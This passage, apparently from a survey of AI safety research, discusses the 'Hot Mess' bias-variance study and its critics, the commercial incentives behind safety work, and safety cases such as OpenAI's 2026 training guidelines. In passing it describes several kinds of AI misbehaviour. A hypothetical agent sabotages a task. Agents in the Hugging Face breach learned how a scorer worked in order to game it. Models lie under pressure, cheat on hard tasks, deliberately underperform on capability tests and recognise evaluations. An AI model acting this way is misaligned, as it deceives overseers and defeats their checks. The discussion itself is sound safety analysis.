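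Model size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. Bias fell faster than variance as model size increased, which suggests that larger models learned the right goal faster than they learned to pursue it consistently.

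Averaging several answers reduced variance in inverse proportion to their number and left bias unchanged, as theory predicts. An agent often can't average over several attempts, because it can't undo actions such as payments or file deletions. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

Critics dispute that conclusion. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* describes a hypothetical model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all its error is variance, but the critic sees no reason to infer that it won't coherently work against people's interests. The critic adds that a rock is perfectly coherent by the same definition, and objects that the study assumes away models that scheme and deceive. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* argues that the experiments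 don't determine the conclusion. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a model with such a small bias would put people in a much better position, and that he trusts measured trends more than thought experiments as a guide to superintelligent systems.

A low bias is good news if the measurement includes the behaviour people fear, but a rare, serious failure hardly affects an average over many tasks. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on each of 9,999 tasks and always sabotages one other task. Its incoherence is 89.9%, compared with 90.0% without the sabotage.

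Hägele and colleagues also state a major limitation. They divide bias into two parts: the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developer intended. They believe their tasks, which had clear right answers, involved little of the second gap. They worry that where developers specify the objective badly, this gap would come to dominate as other errors shrink. The reward-model experiments had this problem, and more effective optimisation of the proxy eventually lowered the gold score.

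The Hugging Face breach also looks more systematic than erratic, because most of the agents involved were trying to learn how the scorer worked. One incident can't establish which kind of failure will be more common, but it shows that current models can coordinate on an unintended goal when their tasks reward it. Improving reliability without improving the objective would not have removed that incentive.

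### Research that would happen anyway

Companies have commercial reasons to make their products reliable, so some researchers question whether work on trustworthiness does much for long-term safety. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, says in *CAIS AI Safety Research* that it does not pursue research that improves safety by improving a model's general capabilities.

This policy matches the rule for choosing research given in *Safetywashing*, to which the Center's researchers contributed. Greater capability also brings greater dangers, which gives a nonprofit with limited funds another reason to leave that work to companies. The policy still allows some research on trustworthiness. The Center's projects include defences against jailbreaks, safeguards that are hard to remove from open models, and CheatBench, a September 2026 test of how often agents cheat when honest work is difficult.

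The MASK benchmark separates honesty, whether a model's statements match its beliefs, from accuracy, whether those beliefs are true. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and many leading models lied when pressured. A developer could therefore reduce false answers by scaling up a model without making it less likely to lie.

An opposing view is that commercial value helps safety research by attracting money and people. Amodei says Anthropic will try to use interpretability for commercial advantage, especially where customers need explanations for decisions, and he invites competitors who dislike this to invest in interpretability too. The two positions are compatible if the commercial work produces methods that also help to find misalignment. But customers pay for explanations they find useful, and studies of reliance show that people can find an explanation convincing without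 getting better at spotting errors.

Others doubt the value of interpretability even for safety. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues that people could probably achieve any goal of interpretability better without it, and applies this particularly to deceptive models. The audit results give this view some support, though the probe in Anthropic's safeguards is a clear counterexample. Nanda takes a middle position. He thinks a method is worth funding if it makes the first very powerful systems safer, even if it would fail against a superintelligence, because those earlier systems could also do great harm.

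Commercial incentives also differ between companies. In FAR.AI's tests, some leading models were far easier to jailbreak than others, so the market had not brought every developer up to the same standard. Even when research is useful in both the short and the long term, some companies may not do it unprompted. A funder should ask what would happen without the money, as well as whether the result would improve a product.

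### Safety cases

Developers need a way to combine different kinds of evidence when they decide whether to train or release a model. One proposal is the safety case, which is borrowed from safety-critical industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context is essential because a safety case for a chatbot would not justify giving the same model control of a company's servers.

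In a safety case, the main claim rests on narrower claims, each with its own evidence. In a set of safety case sketches, Anthropic considers a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety probably infeasible and asks instead for a clear argument that others can check, ideally one that leads to a bound on the probability of catastrophe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes several arguments a developer could use, shown here with one way each could fail.

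| Claim | Possible evidence | How the claim could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't cause a catastrophe | Tests of dangerous capabilities | The model deliberately underperforms |
| Safeguards would prevent the harm | Attacks by people who know the defences | One input defeats several safeguards |
| The model won't use its capabilities to cause a catastrophe | Behavioural tests and inspection of internals | The model recognises the tests |

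Writing down the claims shows how much the case depends on each. If a case needs five independent claims to be true and each has a 95% chance of being true, the case has about a 77% chance of being sound. A case is stronger if either of two claims would be enough to support it, but only to the extent that they wouldn't both fail for the same reason.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation for any frontier reinforcement-learning run to continue. Ideally, the documents would be safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledges that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard to match because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

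The guidelines cover technical safeguards, company procedures and the investigation of incidents. They advise developers to avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks, to hide the chain of thought from automated graders, and to store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. Several senior managers would review each case, and according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, each would have a veto. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert within a set time, the training run would pause automatically. Managers responsible for the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

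The Indian Express notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to use of the finished model inside or outside the company. By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and was requiring a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. It said these requirements were slowing its releases.

A developer that writes and reviews its own safety case has an interest in approving it. A reviewer veto reduces this problem only if at least one reviewer is willing to stop an expensive run. OpenAI says a committee of its foundation's board may oversee decisions. That committee is more removed from the training team but still belongs to the same organisation. An outside reviewer would need access to the failed tests and monitoring records as well as the finished argument, because a developer can make a case look stronger by leaving out the evidence against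 it.
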